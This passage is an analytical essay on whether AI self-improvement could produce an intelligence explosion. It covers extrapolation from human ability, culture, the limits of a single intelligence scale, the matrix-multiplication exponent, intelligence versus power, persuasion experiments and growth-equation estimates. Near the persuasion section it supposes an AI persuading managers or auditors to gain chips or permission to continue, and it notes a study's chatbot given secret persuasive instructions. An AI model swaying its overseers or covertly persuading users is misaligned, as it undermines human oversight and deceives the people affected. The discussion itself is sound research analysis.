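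But the same reasoning weakens the optimists' case. If von Neumann had an ordinary human brain that worked unusually well, his career shows how much such improvements can add, but it is little evidence of what a different kind of mind could do. Suppose achievement doubles with each SD of ability, so that someone five SDs above average achieves 32 times as much as an average person. A second curve could start the same way but level off at 1,000 times the average. At five SDs it gives 31, and no study of people could tell the two curves apart. At 20 SDs, if the scale could be extended that far, the first curve gives about a million and the second just under 1,000.

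Yudkowsky finds it easy to imagine a world in which von Neumann achieved exactly what he did, and a mind with a brain 100 times the size of his, thinking a million times faster, could do a great deal. He concludes that von Neumann's limits are poor evidence that such a mind would achieve little. It is just as easy to imagine a world in which von Neumann's career was the same and the larger brain adds little, so his successes are also poor evidence that such a mind could do much. Human data are a better guide just beyond the human range, because a curve rarely bends sharply exactly where the data stop, but even there they apply only to minds built roughly like ours.

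### Chimpanzees, brains and culture

Yudkowsky's standard response to anyone who argues that superhuman intelligence is impossible is to ask why the argument doesn't also show that humans cannot far outperform chimpanzees. The fact that the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets does not mean that no human could reach the Moon. People and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their genetic material, so a modest biological difference can evidently go with an enormous difference in what a species can do.

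Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also argues from the growth of the human brain. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges the brain only while the extra tissue is worth the energy it uses. If each extra gram brought less benefit than the last and nothing else changed, growth would soon stop. But our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. Yudkowsky infers that extra tissue became more valuable over time, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving. If so, a better design makes additional hardware more useful, which might also be true of AI. Enlarging a brain without improving its design could still bring diminishing returns.

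Our ancestors' brains may have grown for other reasons. If hunting or cooking gave them more energy, they could have supported larger brains even if larger brains were no more useful than before. Natural selection also favors traits that help with reproduction, whether or not they improve problem-solving. If people used their intelligence mainly to outwit one another, everyone might have needed a bigger brain just to keep up, even if the group became no better at anything else.

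The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers a rival explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people dominate other animals mainly because of cumulative culture, the skills and knowledge that each generation inherits, adds to and passes on. He cites European explorers who starved where local people lived well. The explorers were no less intelligent, but they did not know how to find the local food or make it safe to eat. The timing also supports his account. Human brains had reached roughly their present size long before farming began about 12,000 years ago, so most of the technological gap between people and chimpanzees opened while brains stayed about the same size.

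Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that the evolution of human intelligence gives little reason to expect a sudden leap in AI. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology or accumulate culture, so there could have been simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities but had never occurred. Once the abilities began to matter for survival, progress could be sudden. AI developers, however, have aimed at useful abilities from the start, so they have probably made the easy improvements already.

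Chollet supports the cultural view by citing feral children, who grow up without human company and never fully acquire language. Yudkowsky answers by comparing them with animals raised in darkness, in which the part of the brain that handles vision does not develop properly. It needs light because evolution could count on light being there, not because light contains the design of the visual system. Children may need other people in the same way. This is a good reply about feral children, but it does not address Henrich's explorers, who grew up in human societies and still could not work out in months what the local people had learned over many generations.

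If culture explains most of the leap from chimpanzees to humans, we should not expect a single machine slightly more intelligent than a person to produce a similar leap, because people already have culture. But machines may also be better than people at accumulating and sharing knowledge. Yudkowsky points out that every newborn human has to start learning from scratch, whereas software can copy its knowledge directly. A person needs twenty years or more to reach the frontier of a science, and most of that knowledge is lost when they die. On Henrich's account, therefore, the number of AI systems and how well they share discoveries matter at least as much as the ability of any one system.

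### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Both extrapolations assume that there is a scale of intelligence to extend. The technology writer Kelly (2017) denies this in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He thinks that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, because intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is very bad at most of what people do well.

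Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop this view more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them into one score is arbitrary. Suppose a machine scores 10 for mathematics and 2 for vision, while a person scores 5 and 6. If both count equally, the machine has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. If vision counts double, the person has the higher average, about 5.7 to 4.7.

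A single score such as IQ is informative about people because those who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that machines need not follow this pattern, and they call AI a "strange intelligence" that may combine superhuman insight with errors few people would make. Language models, for example, already score above the human average on IQ tests, but that does not give them the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people. So neither a bizarre mistake nor a brilliant result on one task shows how capable a system is at others.

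This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to assign machines an IQ of 300. It is less of a problem for the claim that machines could surpass people, because a machine that did better than a person at every task would score higher however the tasks were weighted. Kelly doubts such a machine could exist, since engineers always have to trade one quality off against another and a specialist tends to beat a generalist. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages as long as our minds work differently from AI.

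Yudkowsky thinks some minds are nonetheless more general than others, and illustrates this with rules for predicting coin flips. One rule always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. It works perfectly for a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, and badly for most other coins. A second rule, due to the mathematician Laplace, learns from experience. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next flip at

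(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives about a 67 per cent chance of heads. Within a few hundred flips, it does almost as well as the fixed rule on the 73 per cent coin, and it also does well on every other biased coin. But if the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule converges to a one-third chance of heads, while a person notices the pattern and then predicts every flip correctly. Each predictor works in a wider range of environments than the one before, and predicts almost as well in the environments where the narrower one does well.

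These examples let us rank some minds by intelligence, but not measure how much more intelligent one is than another. Kelly's animals also show that some pairs of minds can't be ranked. An intelligence explosion as defined here does not require a complete ranking. The feedback depends on abilities that matter for improving AI, so a system could start an explosion even if it were worse than a squirrel at remembering where acorns are buried.

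### Whether speed is enough

Machines have an easily measured advantage in speed. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh adapts Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog to argue that speed alone does not bring intelligence. A dog is unlikely to play chess, however fast it thinks. Walsh adds that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, and doubts that a faster clock speed can replace them.

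The dog example shows that speed cannot supply a missing ability, but speed does help a mind that already has the ability. A mathematician who can prove a theorem in ten years could prove it in less than four days if she thought a thousand times faster and needed nothing from the outside world. AI research does need things from outside, such as the results of experiments. Yudkowsky guesses that speeding up AI researchers a thousandfold, while their experiments still ran on ordinary computers, might speed up progress only fiftyfold, which would still fit fifty years of progress into one.

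Adding more minds is not a reliable substitute for better ones. Yudkowsky recalls a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. He attributes Kasparov's win to how poorly people combine their thinking through speech. AI systems might combine their thinking better.

### Machines that have passed people

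Kelly asked why people could not already be at the maximum of intelligence, but in the board game Go they were not. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days and about 4.9 million games, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, in 2016. Someone who played five games a day for fifty years would play about 91,000. So in Go a fast machine could replace years of human experience after all, given a suitable way of learning.

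Yudkowsky uses AlphaGo Zero against the third premise. Not even von Neumann could have worked out Go strategy alone and then beaten the best players, so the limits of individual people were no guide to the limits of a machine. The example also answers part of the argument from culture, since the program used none of the knowledge that players had built up over many centuries and still surpassed it. But Go suits this kind of learning unusually well, because the rules never change, the computer can simulate the game perfectly, and every game ends with a clear result. Yudkowsky replies that civilisation also taught itself, since nobody else was there to teach it. That is true, but civilisation had to wait for crops to grow, diseases to spread and machines to break down before it could learn from them.

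Mathematics is much broader than Go. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by one unreleased model, on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields, and withdrew three of them for errors within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

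The model made progress on about one problem in eleven. The results show that one system could add to human knowledge in many branches of mathematics, which is much harder to dismiss as a narrow trick than a victory at Go. But we can't use that rate to place the model a particular distance above mathematicians on a common scale, because some of the problems had probably received much less human attention than others. The failures are also hard to interpret, since some of the remaining problems may be beyond this model and others may have no solution of the kind people are looking for.

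### The exponent of matrix multiplication

People had worked hard for more than fifty years on faster ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The ordinary way of multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts how Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969 and how others had brought the exponent down to about 2.371 by 2024. The answer has n² entries, so the exponent cannot be lower than 2, and many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be exactly 2.

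OpenAI's models brought it below 2.258 in September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, in October. The new method started from the multiplication of polynomials, which takes surprisingly little computation, rather than refining the existing techniques. Multiplying two polynomials with ten coefficients each takes 100 multiplications if every pair of coefficients is multiplied. A faster way is to calculate the value of both polynomials at 19 points, multiply the 19 pairs of values, and work out the answer from the products.

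On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better. In *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, Zhou (2026) states that the exponent is exactly 9/4 over every field, meaning any number system where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The proof works by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4, mathematicians could use it to shrink certain networks of simple operations repeatedly, until they were smaller than another theorem allows.

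| Stage | Exponent | Increase in steps when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Record by 2024 | 2.371 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| What many researchers expected to be possible | 2 | 4 times |

The machine did better than people, but it could not do much better, because people had already covered about five-sixths of the distance between the ordinary method's exponent and the limit. No future system, however intelligent, can lower the exponent further. The limit also applies to matrices of a fixed size. According to Maier, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million, five times the number of entries in the answer.

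People also understood the October proof quickly. OpenAI released it on 2 October, and by 22 October *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) had restated it in more familiar terms and extended it from the complex numbers to every field. No chimpanzee could do anything like this with a rocket design. In this case the machine was better than people at finding the idea, but people could then follow it and build on it.

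### Ceilings that the problem sets

On some problems, even a child can reach the best possible performance. In noughts and crosses, a player who makes no mistakes never loses, so a superintelligence could not beat a child who had learned to play perfectly. On other problems, the best possible performance is far above ours, or nobody knows what it is. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to its limits, or that those limits are far beyond it.

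The theory of computation gives further examples. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, and greater intelligence would not change that. Other problems are solvable in principle but become much harder as they get larger. If the best method takes 2ⁿ steps, where n is the size of the problem, a computer a million times faster can handle a problem only about 20 units larger in the same time. Walsh concedes that such results often concern the worst case, and that AI mostly relies on shortcuts that work well enough in practice. But he notes that there are also limits to how good these shortcuts can be.

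A limit on one method is not necessarily a limit on the problem. For decades, techniques for matrix multiplication made little progress in lowering the exponent below 2.38, but that was not the limit, and neither was the commonly expected value of 2. Amanov and colleagues proved in October that the ingredients of the polynomial method could not lower the exponent below 9/4. This left open whether an entirely different method could, until the November proof ruled that out. Slow progress in AI research would be similarly ambiguous, because it could mean that the field was near a real limit or that it needed a new idea.

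### From one domain to self-improvement

According to Walsh, one of the strongest objections to a singularity is that being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's ability at it. Deep learning made computers much better at recognising speech, but this did not help them improve deep learning. People had to design the better algorithms. Walsh sees the same difference in people, who can learn a new skill far more easily than they can get better at learning.

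AlphaGo Zero fits this distinction, even though it improved itself in one sense. Its neural network picked out promising moves, and a search looked ahead from them to choose a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network was then trained to imitate the search, which made later searches stronger. The program became superhuman at Go this way, but it did not get any better at designing Go programs. DeepMind's researchers had designed the network, the search and the training method, and the program could not change any of them.

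The mathematical results are closer to self-improvement, because AI research also requires new ideas and part of it is mathematics. But an AI researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, whereas a mathematician can check a proof by reasoning alone. Success in mathematics is therefore encouraging evidence about AI research, but it can't replace measuring performance in AI research directly.

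The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how the number of steps grows as matrices become extremely large, and Maier expects the new method to change nothing in practical computing. A method that was faster in practice could speed up AI itself, since neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. But the resulting systems could not repeat the improvement, because there is no lower exponent left to find. A self-sustaining acceleration would need improvements that work on real hardware, and enough of them that each round of research could find more.

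## Whether more intelligence brings more power

The sceptics' fourth premise is that a runaway process would need intelligence to bring wealth and power. Patel's remark that physicists do not run the world comes from his essay of 16 May, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026). He had defined intelligence in conversation as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Someone objected that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. By the same definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel accepted that he had in effect defined intelligence as power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are clearly not the most intelligent, and he suspects that extreme power is correlated even more weakly with this skill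 than with height.

On the first definition, more intelligence brings more power because of what the word means, so we learn nothing about AI from it. One way to fix this is to ask how well people would do from the same starting position. Suppose Stalin had arrived in Buenos Aires in 1930 with no money, no followers and no Spanish. We can learn little from his record as a ruler about how he would have done there. Whether intelligence leads to power is a factual question again once we set aside his army and secret police.

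Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government he leads legitimate. A president who loses an election loses most of his power within months, though he is as intelligent as before. Games such as Go, or the negotiation game Diplomacy, give a misleading picture of how much power intelligence brings, because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning.

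This shows that intelligence alone is not enough for power, but intelligence could still contribute a great deal. Someone with an IQ of 70 would have almost no chance of becoming president. Charisma, ambition and a willingness to take risks can also matter without making intelligence unimportant. In Sweden, the cleverest men were the most likely to run large companies, though very few of them did. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, adds that powerful people get around the limits of their own intelligence because "they hire all the physicists". That is true, but it also supports Patel, since the physicists who built the atomic bomb did not decide where to drop it.

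### Research ability and social power

To improve its successor, an AI system has to think of a change, write the code, run an experiment and interpret the result. This takes research ability, not wealth or office, so the fourth premise is wrong about the core of the process. Evidence about how clever people fare in life is more relevant to what a superhuman AI could do in society than to whether an intelligence explosion would happen. The studies of inventors and gifted children are more relevant to an explosion, and they found that achievement kept rising with ability.

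Patel mentions Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Other engineers still used and improved such engines. Similarly, a self-improvement loop requires each generation of AI to inherit the previous generation's discoveries, whether or not the discoverer profits from them.

Power matters to the loop because somebody has to buy the chips, pay for the electricity and allow the work to continue. At present, AI companies, their investors and governments do this. As long as they want faster progress, the AI needs no power of its own. A software explosion could run on chips a company already has, so the company would only need to keep them running. A full-stack explosion would need new chip factories and power stations, which require land, planning approval and a lot of outside funding. Greater intelligence might help to design a better power station,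 but that would not guarantee approval to build it.

A capable AI can also bring in the money needed to expand its capabilities. If a model saves its customers money, they will pay for it, and its developer can spend the revenue on chips. Patel expects something like this, with automated firms winning out through ordinary capitalist competition. The AI would get more computing power without having to own it, while the firm would gain the wealth.

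Governments can refuse permission, but it is unclear how long a refusal would last. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call American export controls on chips a modest measure, but doubt that governments can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The main techniques are well known, and they think rivals can match the leading systems within months. They see no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, although advanced chips come fairly close because very few factories can make them. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, a government that stopped a self-improvement loop at home might only delay it or move it abroad.

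### Copies and groups

Even where power does matter, a single gifted person such as von Neumann is a poor comparison for AI, because a person can work in only one place at a time, while an AI model can run as many copies at once. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of a model. Hiring one person who does twice as much work as a copy would add the equivalent of two copies, whereas replacing the model with one that does twice as much work on the same chips would add the equivalent of 10,000.

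Copies can also share what they learn far more easily than people can. But some work cannot be divided among them. For example, ten thousand copies cannot finish a month-long experiment in four minutes. Nearly identical copies may also all overlook the same mistake.

A person may spend decades rising to a position of trust, whereas a company can give software access to its accounts, code and email in an afternoon. *AI is not normal technology* points out that the American armed forces already use AI and that many people let it answer their messages. If power comes from delegated authority, as Patel argues, AI could obtain a lot of it without winning any contest. The company can also revoke the access if it notices in time that something is wrong.

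A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay argues that people depend on one another because their talents differ. A brilliant physicist may be hopeless at politics, and a successful politician may know little about what physics makes possible. One AI could have both kinds of ability, and thousands of copies of it could pursue the same goals. This assumes that the copies would cooperate, which is a separate question from how able they are.

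In May 2026 Google announced that a team of a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the prompt, the code or the agents' logs. Simple operating systems are also a common student exercise, so the agents may have reproduced existing work. Kapoor and colleagues still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

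The economist Garett Jones argues that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. As Patel summarises his work, a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, but a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Jones thinks this is because a person's intelligence benefits other people. He argues that more intelligent groups save more, cooperate better, choose better economic policies and can run complicated production processes that a single error would ruin.

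To illustrate the last of these effects, suppose a product needs ten workers, each of whom gets their step right 95 per cent of the time. All ten steps then go right about 60 per cent of the time. If one worker improves to 99 per cent, the figure rises only to 62 per cent, but if all ten improve, it rises to 90 per cent. Upgrading a model is like improving all ten workers, because every copy improves at once.

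The data on national IQ are much less secure than this reasoning. The best-known collection comes from the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen. In 2002 they had test results for 81 countries and estimated the averages of another 104 from those of neighbouring or similar countries. Many of the samples were small or unrepresentative. When the psychologist Jelte Wicherts and two colleagues reviewed studies from sub-Saharan Africa in 2010, they found an average of about 82, whereas Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. Defenders of the data reply that they agree closely with international school tests, which use better samples. But these tests partly measure schooling, and rich countries can afford better schools, food and health care, so wealth may raise scores rather than higher intelligence producing wealth. The argument about copies does not depend on resolving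 these disputes, since it assumes only that putting many able workers together brings benefits.

### The limits of forecasting

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the important property is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people have gained it through technology. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. *AI is not normal technology* objects that this claim is true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. In chess, teams of a person and a computer were stronger than computers alone for some years, but eventually the person had nothing to add.

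Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They expected that AI would not be able to do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that humans may already be close to the best possible performance at such tasks, because so much of the outcome is unpredictable.

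Their framework does not rule out an intelligence explosion. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of such a discontinuity. He added that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. Both points are about how AI affects society, and both could be true even if AI research were accelerating rapidly.

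AI has caught up with the best human forecasters but has not clearly passed them. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Two months earlier, *AI is not normal technology* had cited the institute's projection that this would happen by mid-2027.

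The superforecasters, however, made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI is being compared with their performance at a single point in time. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still lead individual bots on a different leaderboard.

Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the market's current price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that none of the 527 entrants up to 11 August, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price. Copying the price would therefore have worked about as well as the best forecasts, so a tie on these questions is weak evidence of equal judgement. We would also expect a tie if everyone were near a limit. So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held up.

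### Persuasion in a conversation

Their doubts about persuasion have held up less well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

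| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was clearly more persuasive than the AI.

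The AI won largely because it could write more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. The AI's superhuman result therefore came from speed and didn't require a deeper understanding of people than a good debater has. People differ far less from one another in speed than they do from machines.

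In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. This comes closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since giving costs the donor money. But giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly against the donor's interests, so strictly speaking the prediction remains untested.

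Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

These participants had agreed to a conversation about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government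 to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, the hidden arguments would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from no change, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

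The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers began suggesting economic topics to everyone. This lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimate was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who encountered the argument because of the secret instructions. A passing mention is much less persuasive than a full discussion. Users of the persuasive version also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

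Velez and colleagues told their model to be restrained, and a more determined company could have trained its model to be more persuasive. But pushing harder would also have made the attempt easier to notice. The results support Patel's view that influence depends heavily on whether people choose to listen, so an AI can win almost any argument it gets into and still change few votes.

To obtain more chips or permission to continue, however, an AI might need to persuade only a few managers or officials, rather than millions of voters. Some of them may already discuss their decisions with it at length. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that AI systems with the wrong goals could sway the people responsible for auditing them. Such people have more at stake than a survey participant and can consult colleagues before they decide. They could also insist on short answers and take their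 time over them. That would remove the AI's advantage over a human advocate but, based on the experiment's figures, leave it about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

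## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

An AI system that works on its own successor needs research ability more than power. But each improvement it finds both adds to its capacity for research and uses up one of the easier ideas. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson show how these effects combine, using imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first the available chips can run one researcher. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two.

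If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows if it takes more. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many, progress accelerates, as in the commenter's reply to Thorstad, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

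### The growth equation

The usual way to make this precise is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress:

dA/dt = d × R^k × A^(1 − b)

Applied to AI, A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The d on the right is a constant. The exponent k allows for duplicated work. If k is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if k is 0.5 they make it only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent b captures ideas getting harder to find, as we can see by dividing both sides by A to get the percentage growth rate:

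(dA/dt) ÷ A = d × R^k × A^(−b)

If b is positive, the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers achieves falls as A rises. With b at 0.5, each doubling of A cuts that rate by 29 per cent.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so R = C × A. Ord traces this step back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. The growth rate becomes

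(dA/dt) ÷ A = d × C^k × A^(k − b)

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the exponent k − b. Progress accelerates if k is larger than b, because the growth rate then rises with A, and slows if b is larger. Economists usually express this with the ratio r = k/b, called the returns to research, so the condition for acceleration is r > 1. When k is 1, r is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When k is smaller, the same holds once we discount the duplicated work.

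Each doubling of A multiplies the time the next one takes by 2^(b − k). If k is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the doublings take this many months:

| Doubling | r = 2 (b = 0.5) | r = 1 (b = 1) | r = 0.7 (b = 1.43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 16 |
| Third | 6.0 | 12 | 22 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 29 |
| Total for ten doublings | 40 | 120 | 642 |

At r = 2, infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. At r = 0.7, a thousandfold improvement takes 53 years.

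Whether progress accelerates is determined by r, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on k. If r stays at 2 but k is only 0.5, the second doubling takes 10.1 months instead of 8.5, and the equation reaches infinity after about 75 months instead of 41.

### Ideas getting harder to find

Thorstad took his figures on Moore's law from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity, which is a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it, and found it falling everywhere they looked. In a 2017 draft, they estimated that it fell by about 6.8 per cent a year for computer chips and 5 per cent for seed yields. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated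 workers. This number had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while the economy's productivity growth had declined somewhat, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

Falling research productivity in these findings shows only that b is greater than zero. It doesn't rule out an explosion, because progress can still accelerate if b is less than k. In computer chips, for example, transistor density grew by about 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by about 6.8 per cent, which makes r about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though they suspect both are somewhat too high. Ideas for better chips were getting much harder to find, but a research workforce that grew as fast as chip density would still have found them at an accelerating rate.

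The American economy gives the opposite result. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, and research effort by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, at which each doubling would take six and a half times as long as the last. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares four methods, of which this division is the simplest. It works best when inputs and outputs both grow at steady rates. The paper's more elaborate method, which fits a version of Jones's equation with random fluctuations, gave about 0.25 for the same data. Bloom and colleagues had estimated about 0.32.

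The estimates are close, but the evidence behind them is weak. Research effort and productivity rose together so steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, that 66 years of data contain only about as much information about k and b separately as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that k is zero, which would mean that research effort made no difference to growth. These data therefore don't establish that more researchers led to faster growth in America, and that belief needs other support.

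Researchers also have to decide whose effort to count. For a chess program, they could count only the people working on the leading programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. Suppose efficiency grows by 40 per cent a year, the small group by 50 per cent and the large group by 20 per cent. Then r is 0.8 for the small group and 2 for the large one, so the equation predicts a slowdown or an explosion depending on which group they count. Erdil and colleagues add that software may also have improved because researchers had more computing power for their experiments, in which case an estimate based on people alone overstates their contribution.

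### Estimates for AI software

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r for several kinds of software from the research group Epoch AI, where Erdil and colleagues worked:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Programs for solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, by the amount of training data needed | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning and scheduling | 1.1 |
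| Computer chess | 0.8 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI. Epoch compared the fall in the computation needed to train a system to a given standard with the growth in the number of researchers in the field. Its range for r was 0.8 to 2.4. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take 19 per cent longer than the last, and at the top it would take a third less time. Training efficiency is also not quite what the equation describes, because running more AI researchers on the same chips requires finished systems that use less computation to run, and progress in training does not guarantee that.

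Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates by judgement. They thought r might be up to twice as high if they included improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts and tools, and perhaps twice as high again if they counted new abilities as well as gains in efficiency. Their best guess was therefore 1 to 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power grew throughout the period the data cover, whereas it would stay fixed in a software explosion. The final range runs from a rapid slowdown at 0.5, where each doubling takes twice as long as the last, to the rapid explosion shown in the first table at 2.

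A newer estimate is no more decisive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52. Even if 1.07 were exactly right, the explosion would be slow. With k at 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the second doubling would take about 11.5 months, and the equation would take more than 22 years to reach infinity.

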